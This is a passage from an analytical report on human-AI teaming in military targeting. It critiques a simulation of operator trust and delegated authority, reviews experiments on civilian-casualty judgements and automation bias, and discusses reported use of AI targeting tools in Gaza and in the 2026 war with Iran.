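Like Maathuis's later count of verdicts, the simulation uses system dynamics, but its six quantities influence each other. Human expertise is the operator's knowledge of this particular mission. AI competence is the program's accuracy in the current context and its ability to generalise. Shared situation awareness is how closely the operator and the program agree about what is going on. The other three are the operator's trust in the program, the authority delegated to it, and the operator's cognitive load, or mental workload.

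| Quantity | Start | Rate of change | Plain reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expertise, H | 0.50 | α₁ × feedback from the program − β₁ × C | The operator learns from the program, and workload erodes that knowledge |
| AI competence, A | 0.40 | α₂ × feedback from the operator − β₂ × σ | Corrections improve the program, and an uncertain environment makes it less accurate |
| Shared awareness, S | 0.25 | γ₁ × synchronisation − γ₂ × observation gap | Updates bring the two views together, and whatever one side has missed pulls them apart |
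| Trust, T | 0.40 | δ₁ × PG − δ₂ × EQ | Trust depends on how the program performs compared with the operator, and on its explanations |
| Delegated authority, U | 0.20 | k₁ × T + k₂ × S − k₃ × σ | Trust and shared awareness raise authority, and uncertainty lowers it |
| Cognitive load, C | 0.30 | θ₁ × task rate − θ₂ × (1 − U) | Incoming tasks add load, and delegation should relieve it |

Here σ is the uncertainty of the environment, which is 0.35 in the scenario. The numbered Greek letters and the three k's are constants that weight each influence.

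Maathuis and Cools also describe five feedback loops. In the two that amplify change, better explanations speed up learning, and a program that performs well gains authority, which gives it more data and may improve it further. The other three limit change. Authority falls as uncertainty grows, more authority brings more supervision and more requests for explanation, and a workload above a safety threshold reduces authority and slows the arrival of new tasks.

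### An hour in a coastal city

The scenario is a plan to disable the air-defence network of a coastal city. A cyberattack through a flaw unknown to the defenders would shut down the network's command servers for 60 minutes, so that crewed aircraft could enter the airspace and suppress the defences. Civilians depend on the same infrastructure, so the attack could also cut a hospital's telemetry links and disrupt the control of shipping.

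The operator and the program have one hour to plan. The program supplies graphs of what would happen under other choices, with confidence bounds. Its explanations have a quality of 0.75. The operator marks the civilian systems at risk and any ethical constraints, and these markings have a quality of 0.65.

For the first half-hour, the simulated team does fairly well. Both members learn, the program's authority rises gradually, the workload stays manageable and the proportionality score remains slightly positive. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight loop can reduce the program's authority. Authority drops abruptly, the military advantage turns negative and the expected civilian harm stays high. The score is positive for 44 per cent of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools judge that too little for legal sufficiency, so the team should delay the strike, cancel it or replan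 it.

### How authority rises and falls

A system has adjustable autonomy if its freedom to act can change during the work. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes three ways to trigger a change: the user orders it, an algorithm responds to the demands of the task, or the system infers that the user is tired or inattentive. In the apartment case, the commander might let the program rerun its estimates freely until a camera fails, then require approval for each rerun.

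In the simulation, an equation makes the adjustment. With the constants that Maathuis and Cools give (0.45, 0.35 and 0.25) and the starting values, it comes to

change in U = 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18.

The second and third terms happen to cancel, so authority starts rising at 0.18, but the equation doesn't give a time unit. If the rate is per hour and nothing else changes, authority reaches only 0.38 by the end of planning. If it is per minute, the program has full authority in less than five minutes.

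The scenario's policy requires authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes. At these starting values, however, authority would fall only if uncertainty exceeded (0.18 + 0.0875) / 0.25 = 1.07. The other quantities seem to run from 0 to 1. If uncertainty does too, authority would still rise slightly at maximum uncertainty.

A loss of trust doesn't easily stop authority from rising either. With uncertainty at 0.35 and shared awareness at its starting value of 0.25, authority stops rising only when trust reaches zero. The published equation can therefore produce the reported collapse only if shared awareness falls below 0.25, trust becomes negative, or some other rule overrides the equation. The brake on overload may be such a rule, but the equation for authority doesn't include workload.

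The policy also allows authority to rise only as trust and shared awareness converge, but the equation adds the two, so one can compensate for a lack of the other. If the operator and the program agreed on nothing, authority would still rise at a rate of 0.18 − 0.0875 = 0.0925. Multiplying trust by awareness would at least make both necessary.

A deeper difficulty is that U is a single number for everything the program does. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the program might be watching more of the network, or it might have started to decide how much harm is acceptable. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites advice to give machines a lot of autonomy in gathering and analysing information but less in making high-risk decisions. The division of work on the apartment building followed the same idea. The program watches for changes by itself and has no part in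 the weighing. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), on robots in hazardous environments, proposes variable autonomy partly to leave room for human responsibility when a situation calls for value judgements. Here, a separate U for each task, with the one for weighing fixed at zero, would leave responsibility for the weighing with humans.

People may also need to change the settings as the work progresses. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies and concluded that human-AI teams work best when users can, among other things, adjust autonomy and delegation between phases of a task.

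### Two doubtful signs

According to Maathuis and Cools, the second term in the trust equation prevents reliance on opaque or poorly justified recommendations. But if EQ stands for explanation quality, as it appears to, the minus sign means that better explanations reduce trust. A program with an explanation quality of 0.75 would lose trust through this term three times as fast as one with 0.25. Replacing EQ with 1 − EQ would make the term match the description.

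The first term is also a problem. Maathuis and Cools describe it as a comparison of the program's competence with the operator's, which start at 0.40 and 0.50. If PG is simply the difference, it starts at −0.10, and trust falls from the first minute for any positive constants, even with the corrected second term. This is hard to reconcile with a good first half-hour, so perhaps the code uses another formula.

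They also call this quantity "trust calibration", but in the model it is an amount of trust, and more of it always means more authority. Calibration would depend on the gap between trust and competence. If the two scales are comparable, a trust of 0.40 in a program with a competence of 0.40 is arguably calibrated already. If trust then rose to 0.80 but the program did not improve, calibration would get worse and the program would gain authority.

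The workload equation subtracts 1 − U, the share of the work that the operator still does by hand. The term therefore lowers workload most when the operator does everything personally, although Maathuis and Cools describe it as the relief that comes from delegating. One of their loops is consistent with the equation, since giving the program more authority means more supervision. Rebensky and colleagues likewise note that monitoring more automated systems can raise workload and make people less aware of the situation.

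The editorial *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates* reports an experiment in which 41 people, more than half of whom had never flown a drone, classified soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral with the help of four simulated drones. At the lowest of four levels of autonomy, the drones only found the soldiers. At the highest, they also classified them, and the participant could overrule the result. Performance, stress and workload appeared better at the two higher levels, while trust did not differ significantly. For this task, at least, delegation seems to have relieved people, which supports the verbal description over the printed sign.

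Once the sign is corrected so that delegation reduces the operator's workload, one of the brakes makes overload worse. It takes authority away from the program when the operator is overloaded, which adds to the operator's workload. The brake then cuts authority again, and the operator ends up doing nearly everything. Slowing the arrival of tasks can prevent this, but only if the tasks can wait. The problem doesn't arise with the printed sign, because doing more by hand then lowers the workload.

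### Distrust and military advantage

Strangely, the military advantage falls because the program loses authority. Maathuis and Cools explain that the advantage in their model depends partly on that authority. But an hour without air defences is worth the same to the attacker whether a person or a program drew up the plan. According to the ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 leaflet on cyberattacks, the word "direct" requires a causal relation between the attack and the advantage. An operator's confidence in planning software isn't an effect of the attack.

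The link could be defended on the grounds that a program with more authority might finish the plan sooner or time the attack better, which would improve the aircraft's chances. The model would then need to include the chance of success. A lower chance would shrink the advantage towards zero, but it would not explain a negative advantage, which implies that the attacker expects to be worse off after disabling the enemy's air defences.

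The link is more dangerous when trust is too high. If the operator overrates the program, authority rises and increases the calculated advantage, so more civilian harm can count as proportionate in the model even though nothing has changed at the hospital or in the air-defence network. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would therefore make the same attack look more proportionate.

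The team's condition should instead affect how reliable the assessment is. In the apartment case, tired analysts are more likely to get the estimate of 8 wrong, but their fatigue doesn't change how many residents a bomb would kill. A more convincing model would let overload and poor shared awareness widen the range of 3 to 20 without changing the value of the command post.

Legal sufficiency is another weak point, because Maathuis and Cools neither define it nor derive it from a legal source. In law, proportionality depends on what the attacker can reasonably expect when deciding on and launching the attack, and there is no minimum share of planning time during which the attack must look proportionate. A plan might look excessive for the first 34 minutes of an hour, until engineers find a way to spare the hospital's connection, and acceptable for the remaining 26. Its score is positive for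 about 43 per cent of the hour, yet the attack may well be lawful. Another plan might look acceptable for 53 minutes, until the staff learn that the attack would also shut down an intensive care unit. Its score is positive for about 88 per cent of the hour, but the staff may have to call off the attack.

Maathuis and Cools also mention civilian fibre outages that exceed "legal thresholds", but the proportionality rule sets no numerical threshold. In the ICRC's view, disabling civilian systems counts as harm even without physical damage. Since the law treats a concerted attack as a whole, the staff would have to count harm to people near the launchers as well as the broken connections if the aircraft go on to bomb the air defences.

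### Ten missing constants

The six equations contain 13 constants, and Maathuis and Cools publish only three of them, all in the equation for authority. They also leave out the formula for the proportionality score and the formulas for several inputs, such as the feedback between operator and program. As a result, nobody else can reproduce the 44 per cent or test how much it depends on the missing constants.

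The choice of constants can reverse a result. Suppose the program's feedback equals its explanation quality of 0.75. With α₁ and β₁ both at 0.1, the operator's expertise initially changes by 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.30 = +0.045. If β₁ is 0.3 instead, the change is −0.015, and the operator knows less about the mission as planning proceeds.

Publications in this field often leave out details needed to repeat a simulation. Rahmandad and Sterman (2012), in *Reporting Guidelines for Simulation-based Research in Social Sciences*, treat equations, all parameters and initial values as the minimum a publication must include. They checked 27 articles with simulation results from two years of *System Dynamics Review*, and only eight gave the parameter values needed to repeat the main run.

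Some tests would have been possible without outside help. Maathuis reports testing her later model of the weighing under extreme conditions, checking that its units match, and running it with varied inputs. The co-learning paper reports none of these tests. Testing the trust equation at an extreme, with explanation quality set to 1, should have revealed the doubtful sign at once.

Maathuis and Cools instead consider the model effective because it reproduces behaviour expected from military doctrine, such as withdrawing autonomy under uncertainty. But they built in that behaviour by giving uncertainty a minus sign in the equation for authority, so its appearance in the simulation shows at most that the program runs as intended.

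### Uses for a simulated team

A system dynamics model of an insurgency can help people understand how several influences interact over time. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (2016) acknowledges that few people would claim such a model reliably predicts the insurgency's future. One example linked an armed group's attacks, costs and financial support, and its makers found that the results agreed qualitatively with what was known about the group. Maathuis and Cools do not compare their simulated team with a real one.

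Their model does suggest a risk worth studying, that trust may collapse faster than a team can reorganise its work. For example, the program might mistake the hospital's connection for a military one halfway through the hour. An operator who noticed and stopped believing the program's other results would have to recheck 30 minutes of work in the 30 minutes that remain. A designer could use a corrected simulation to compare ways of handling this, such as withdrawing the program's authority over one task at a time or over all tasks at once. Running the simulation thousands of times would take much less effort than an exercise, which occupies a planning staff for days.

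The constants would have to come from such exercises. Researchers could plant an error in the program's output and record how quickly the staff notice it, which tasks they take back, and how their workload and estimates change. If a staff needed ten minutes to take over the work and the simulation predicted two, the modellers would know to start by correcting the simulated takeover time.

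## How well do people judge, with and without a machine's advice?

Equations determine how a simulated team behaves, so evidence about how people judge attacks has to come from experiments with people. Some researchers have asked lawyers, philosophers and officers, without any advice from a machine, how much civilian harm a given target would justify. Others have given volunteers or cadets a machine's advice about who is an enemy, or about whose lives to put first, and counted how often they changed their minds.

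### How many deaths may a headquarters cost?

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of unaided judgement. The researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American adults chosen to resemble the population. The scenarios and figures are in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a research report in Hebrew.

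In both scenarios, state B has invaded state A without justification, and the war has lasted two weeks. State A can attack B's main headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, which would have tactical value because B has two others. Each target is next to a densely populated area. State A has no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow.

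Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was could then call the attack permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to specify. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

Laypeople spread themselves fairly evenly over "no deaths", "a number" and "almost any number". Some of the last group may hold an attitude that Danielson et al. (2024) describe among supporters of total war, who may see enemy civilian deaths as acceptable or even desirable. Academics and officers mostly avoided both extremes, as one would expect of people who know the rule. But their numbers were far apart:

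| Group | Headquarters: median limit (middle half of answers) | Air base: median limit (middle half of answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Laypeople | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

If an attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, at least half of the officers who gave a number would forbid it, and at least a quarter would allow it even if it killed 200. The most extreme answers are not visible in the table. A few officers wrote down enormous numbers, which raised the average limit for the headquarters to 11,448 deaths.

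Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient test of agreement, in which the interquartile range of a group's answers divided by their median should not exceed 1. Every group failed, even when the researchers separated Americans from the rest. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers did worst, with 5.43 for the same target. The cut-off of 1 is a convention, but a range of 50 to 500 would not count as agreement under any reasonable cut-off.

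Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers named a number for the headquarters, so the spread covers only people who were willing to give one. Statman and colleagues count the experts' sensitivity to the target's value as a success, but the medians show it only for the academics (125 for the headquarters against 50 for the air base). The officers' median was 50 for both targets, and their sensitivity appears only when one compares each person's two answers. On average, the same officer allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. An individual expert therefore seems to apply the rule in the right direction, allowing more deaths for the more valuable target, but experts differ in how many they allow.

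### Where the disagreement comes from

In a comment printed with the research report, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions about killing bystanders, and different assessments of the military advantage. The scenario called the headquarters valuable but said nobody could predict how much its loss would affect the war. One officer may have imagined that the command system would collapse, and another that a deputy would take over within the hour. Some of the disagreement could therefore be about facts, and better information about the target might reduce it. The experiment can't show how much, because everybody read the same vague description.

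Nationality mattered more than profession. Americans, both academics and officers, set higher limits than the others and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues attribute part of this wider disagreement to how people perceive quantities. The difference between 500 and 600 feels smaller than the difference between 5 and 105, so answers vary more as they get larger. They found no substantial difference between lawyers and philosophers, or between officers with and without combat experience. Officers in both armies learn the same rule but set different limits, so a program trained on one army's decisions would learn that army's limits along with the law.

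In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the gap as a missing coefficient, the number by which one would multiply a military value to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. He and his colleagues had hoped experts could supply it. Maathuis's agent-based model uses roughly the same number as its threshold α, but she published no value for α.

All of these answers date from before August 2019 and concern an imaginary war between two states, so they provide little evidence of the limits that American or Israeli officers would set now. Experts can respond sensibly to facts and still disagree about limits. In an earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, first published in 2016, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings and found that their judgements responded to legally relevant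 facts.

### A figure of 30

The experiment also included a small test of anchoring, the effect Dorsey fears casualty figures will have. Some participants read that the army expected the attack to kill about 30 civilians. That estimate shouldn't affect how many deaths the target could justify.

Statman and colleagues report that the figure influenced academics and laypeople but not officers. Academics and laypeople tended to give lower limits after seeing the 30, which is consistent with anchoring. But the evidence is weak. For academics, the estimated hazard ratio is 1.61 (1 would mean no effect) with a standard error of 0.52, and an effect of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence is also weak for effects of the order of the two scenarios and of whether the attack lay in the past or the future. None of these effects is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level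 in any group.

The officers' apparent immunity is also weak evidence, because with 123 officers in that analysis and answers ranging from a handful of deaths to many thousands, a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. It is still unclear whether a commander who sees "8 expected deaths" before thinking about the command post will set a different limit from one who thinks first. Repeating the experiment with many more officers would be a simple way to find out, since it needs only two versions of a page of text.

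### Judging an attack by its result

Anyone who reviews a strike afterwards is prone to a different error, outcome bias. This is the tendency to call a decision wrong because it turned out badly, although the legal test depends only on what the attacker could have known. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested for it with three invented attacks.

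One experiment was modelled on a strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a river bank, and local people came to siphon off the fuel. An American jet bombed the trucks at the request of German forces, killing up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers because they had not known that civilians were there. Furze (2019), in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, reports that some participants read that no civilians had died and others read that civilians had died, while every fact known before the attack stayed the same.

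Most participants in all four groups let the result affect their answer to some degree. Australian officers did so less than students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with field combat experience did so least. Broude and Levy cautiously conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to the bias than legal experts. In the other experiment, combat experience did not improve agreement, so it may help people ignore the result but not decide what "excessive" means.

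Outcome bias can distort a force's opinion of its software too. In the apartment case, the program may soundly estimate 8 deaths, but 20 people die because a gas main explodes. A staff that judges by results will stop using a good program. More dangerously, if the program carelessly estimates 8 deaths and nobody dies because the building is empty, the same staff may decide that the program is reliable. Outcome bias can also affect experts who rate past strikes for researchers, so the researchers would have to hide the outcomes from them.

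Levy also told Furze that people who expect others to judge them in hindsight tend to act more cautiously. That might protect civilians, but it could also lead a commander to accept whatever the program recommends because doing so seems easier to defend.

### What a test can score

Nobody can score the accuracy of a team's proportionality judgment without an agreed right answer. A researcher could use a panel's majority view instead, but if seven out of ten officers approve a strike on a command post, a team that refuses for a good reason gets the same score as one that refuses because it misread the map.

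Agreement can also be a misleading measure of judgement once a machine gives advice. Statman and colleagues treat it as necessary for reliable judgement but not sufficient, since experts can agree on a mistake. Suppose that seven in ten officers agree without advice, and that all ten follow the same program when they consult it. Agreement rises to ten in ten even if the program's recommendation is wrong.

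Researchers can still test some parts of the weighing. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that experts converge on extreme cases, so a team that approves destroying a village because of one sniper has plainly failed. Such cases are a useful minimum test, although people need the least help with them. Researchers can also check whether a team's verdicts contradict each other, as one could with Maathuis's table of 54 cases, and whether a verdict changes when only the street names are changed.

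Amichai Cohen, another commentator on the Hebrew report, thinks the search for a number misses the point. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather information, plan carefully, warn people and investigate afterwards. This reading makes a team easier to examine, because an observer can see whether the team has done these things, though it leaves open how many deaths are too many. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the experiment, moves further from numbers and suggests viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character.

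Harm estimates, by contrast, can eventually be checked against the actual number of deaths. A single strike says little about a program's accuracy, but many strikes can reveal a consistent error. Suppose a program predicts 8 deaths for each of 100 strikes, but the actual average is 11, with a standard deviation of 6. The standard error of the average is 6 / √100 = 0.6, so the gap of 3 is five standard errors, and chance is a very poor explanation for it.

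Only approved strikes produce a death toll to compare with the program's estimates, and this can skew the comparison. Suppose that every proposed strike would kill 10 people on average, and that the program estimates 7 half the time and 13 the other half, so that it is right on average. A commander who approves only estimates of 10 or less will launch only the strikes rated at 7. These will still kill 10 people on average, so the estimates for launched strikes will be 3 too low on average. This is the error that matters to the people in those buildings, and a test on all the proposals would miss it. Researchers therefore need data on both the approved strikes and the full set of proposals. For strikes that nobody launches, they can at least check the program's count of people in the building against later observation.

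### Friend or enemy, in ten seconds

Most experiments with machine advice have used tasks that have a right answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest, a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

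After five practice rounds with feedback, all participants judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden, in 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an algorithm, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

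Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but they had no reason to change it when the advice agreed with them. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice contradicted participants in about half of these rounds, so they changed their answer in up to 46 per cent of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to trust it too much, and those who know a lot to fall in between. The rate at which people changed their answers on an algorithm's advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to 25 per cent near the middle, then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

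The data do show the curve, but it is shallow and few people are at its upper end. The average participant scored 0.23 on an index that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so those who did may differ in other ways. More fundamentally, the top of the curve may not reflect appropriate reliance. A person who seldom switches may be good at spotting wrong advice or may simply be stubborn, and the rate of switching doesn't distinguish the two.

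The participants were also poor at the task. In untimed practice rounds, they correctly identified 2.65 aircraft out of 5 on average, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser. Participants who did better in practice sensibly switched less, but only by about one percentage point for each additional correct answer.

Horowitz and Kahn's findings apply mostly to the early steps of a proportionality assessment, in which staff establish what the target is. They argue that ordinary people are a fair substitute here because junior personnel do this kind of identification. That may hold for a quick look at a silhouette, but it is less convincing for a certified analyst who has estimated collateral damage for years, and it doesn't hold at all for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The findings give some reason to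 worry about a half-day introduction to AI for targeting staff, since people with a little knowledge of AI switched their answers most. But public experience of AI has grown a great deal since the survey, so switching may now be most common at a different level of knowledge.

Deference to automation in air defence has already led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The operators worked in an organisation whose established practice was to rely on the automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use army and navy air defence as one of three case studies. They look for remedies in training, design and procedures, so they don't treat automation bias purely as the operator's failing.

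### A robot that guesses

A year later, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported a laboratory experiment with deliberately worthless advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants were told that they were flying a simulated drone and reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

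The robot agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people got 72.1 per cent of their initial answers right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. When deciding whether to fire, they also went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of these cases. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to these choices. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, people again gave way in most disagreements, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

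Were these people foolish? They had no way of knowing that the robot was guessing, since nobody told them afterwards who had been right. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)].

With p = 0.72 and a robot that guesses (r = 0.5), the probability that the person is right when the two disagree is 0.72, so the person should never give way. With a robot as good as the person (r = 0.72), it is 0.5, and both answers are equally likely to be right. With r = 0.9, it is about 0.22, and the person should nearly always give way. A reversal rate of 58 per cent is roughly what we would expect if people assumed that the robot was about as good as they were. That assumption was wrong, but not unreasonable, because the robot was introduced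 as a partner in the task.

The participants also kept some of their own judgement. If they had reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, they would have ended up about 46 per cent correct. They did better because they reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident (66 out of 100, against 49 for those who changed them). People who had first seen civilians were less willing to change than people who had first seen enemies, so the advice had less influence where following it meant killing someone.

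The experiment by Holbrook and colleagues is relevant because participants received no feedback. The researchers did not mean the task to resemble real target identification, and recalling a symbol from a fading memory is very different from an afternoon's surveillance. But an analyst who counts 20 people in the apartment building and sees the program report 12 is in the same position as the participants, unless somebody has told the analyst how often the program has been right about such buildings. The formula needs a value for *r*, which can only come from a record of past estimates and outcomes. An operator can't achieve calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability in the case at hand, by concentrating harder.

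### Whose lives come first

Neither of these tasks involves weighing one consideration against another. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest, with 62 American military cadets. For three months, the cadets had used an assistant in command-and-control exercises to help them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a human who gave the same support for the other 21.

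At the end, each cadet faced a dilemma about an imaginary war, with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million deaths. The cadets chose first on their own, again after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and a third time after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

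Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, and the median answer moved one step towards sacrificing civilians. Twenty-eight of those 30 changed their answer again after the opposite recommendation. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

Whether the advice came from a robot or a human seemed to make little difference. The first recommendation swayed 48.8 per cent of the cadets advised by a robot and 47.6 per cent of those advised by a human. But the groups were so small that the true share for the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 points lower than for the human to 27 points higher, so the experiment can't establish that the two have equal influence.

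More troubling, about half the cadets changed their minds even though the advice contained no new facts. They already had the death tolls, and the advice only stated which total should matter. The equivalent in a planning cell would be a program that leaves the estimate for the apartment building at 8 deaths and adds a statement that eliminating the command staff should take priority. A change of mind is harder to defend after a statement like that than after a warning that expected deaths have risen to 13.

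The number should be interpreted cautiously. No control group answered three times without advice, and some people change an answer merely because they are asked again. The recommendations always came in the same order, so the second may have worked partly because it came last, or because it returned the cadets to the answer most of them had already preferred. The dilemma also differs in important ways from a proportionality assessment. It involves millions of lives and asks people to sacrifice civilians as a means of saving soldiers, while the law concerns incidental harm from an attack on a military target. The cadets were also 19 years old on average. A colonel with twenty years' experience of arguing with lawyers might be harder to sway, or might be swayed just as easily but be better at explaining the change.

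Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems show competing values together instead of one after another. Their result makes this plausible, but they didn't test it. A simple test would be to give half the cadets both recommendations on one page and the other half the same recommendations one after another.

### Reasons, pressure and the order of events

The aids in the aircraft and drone experiments gave a verdict without reasons, so the experiments don't show whether explanations would have helped. An explanation such as "I counted only the people visible from the north side" would let an analyst catch the error, but a fluent, empty one might make bad advice more persuasive. A test of explanations would have to measure both whether people reject more wrong advice and whether they keep accepting right advice.

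The evidence on time pressure is only slightly better. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers on an algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often when the task was harder. But the harder rounds both cut the time from 10 seconds to 7 and showed less of the aircraft, so the extra switching may have come from the poorer view. We also can't infer much from a three-second cut about a staff that has twenty minutes for an assessment when it would like a day.

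In all three experiments, participants also committed to an answer before they heard the advice, which probably made them look more independent than they would be at work. In a targeting cell, the program's estimate is often the first number anyone sees, so the analyst has no earlier judgement to defend. If people abandon their own answer in around half of all disagreements, they would probably depart even less often from a figure they saw before forming their own. A force could require analysts to record a rough estimate first, as the experimenters did. This would take a few minutes per target and would also show how often the analyst and the program disagree and which of them turns out to be right.

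Taking the program away may not restore the judgement people had before they used it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified images with the help of a biased program. In the third, participants who had worked with the program kept making its errors after it was removed, and made them on ambiguous images too. The errors did not fade over the unassisted trials, so the participants had apparently adopted the program's rule. If a force finds that its software has been leaving armed shopkeepers out of the civilian count and returns to counting by hand, its analysts may keep leaving them out.

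## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show?

In the experiments, researchers controlled the advice and usually knew which answers were right. Accounts of real targeting come from journalists, unnamed officials, and armed forces and companies with reputations to protect. These accounts are harder to interpret, but a few suggest where a team of people and software went wrong.

### Twenty seconds per target

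Israeli forces used at least two programs to find targets in Gaza. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by the British watchdog group Airwars, briefly describes both. The Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender identified people by their apparent links to Hamas and at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets.

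An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, handled dozens a day, and felt like nothing more than "a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. But a shortage of time may not explain the 20 seconds, since even fifty targets a day would take less than 17 minutes. Perhaps other duties filled the rest of the day, or perhaps the source had nothing to check the names against. If there was nothing to check against, spending five minutes on each target would have helped little unless somebody also supplied evidence from outside Lavender.

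This is one unnamed person's account, so it can't show how other officers worked. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes.

Both programs propose targets, so their errors are first of all errors of distinction. If Lavender lists somebody who isn't a fighter, there is no lawful target and nothing to weigh civilian harm against. Casualty limits per strike and estimates of how many people were in a building, which +972 Magazine and the New York Times investigated in 2024, affect the proportionality assessment even if the target is a fighter.

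A wrong occupancy estimate distorts the expected harm. Suppose the staff in the apartment case believe that 20 people are at home, but displaced relatives have moved in and there are 40. If the bomb kills 40 per cent of the people at home, the staff will estimate 8 deaths when they should estimate 16. With a limit of 10, the strike goes ahead, although it would not have gone ahead with a correct count.

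A fixed limit on civilian deaths can also replace the proportionality assessment. An approval threshold at least sends some cases to a senior officer. But if a force allows up to 10 civilian deaths for any junior fighter, and officers treat that number as permission, nobody weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for strikes within the limit.

### Maven in the war with Iran

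The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. It combines radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield (Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Since late 2024 it has also included Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

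Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes courses of action, including which munitions to use. Klare adds that commanders can have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Maven therefore contributes to nearly every phase of the targeting cycle.

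Officials insist that people still decide. According to Klare, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools sift through data so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster". Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Several people familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools like Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders.

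Maven doesn't weigh civilian harm against military advantage in any of these descriptions, but two of its functions come close. It ranks targets by strategic importance, which is a judgement about military advantage, and it recommends munitions, the choice of which partly determines how many civilians will die. A commander who receives a highly ranked target with a recommended bomb therefore gets much of the assessment from the software. How the system determines "strategic importance" matters a lot, but the officials' remarks don't explain it.

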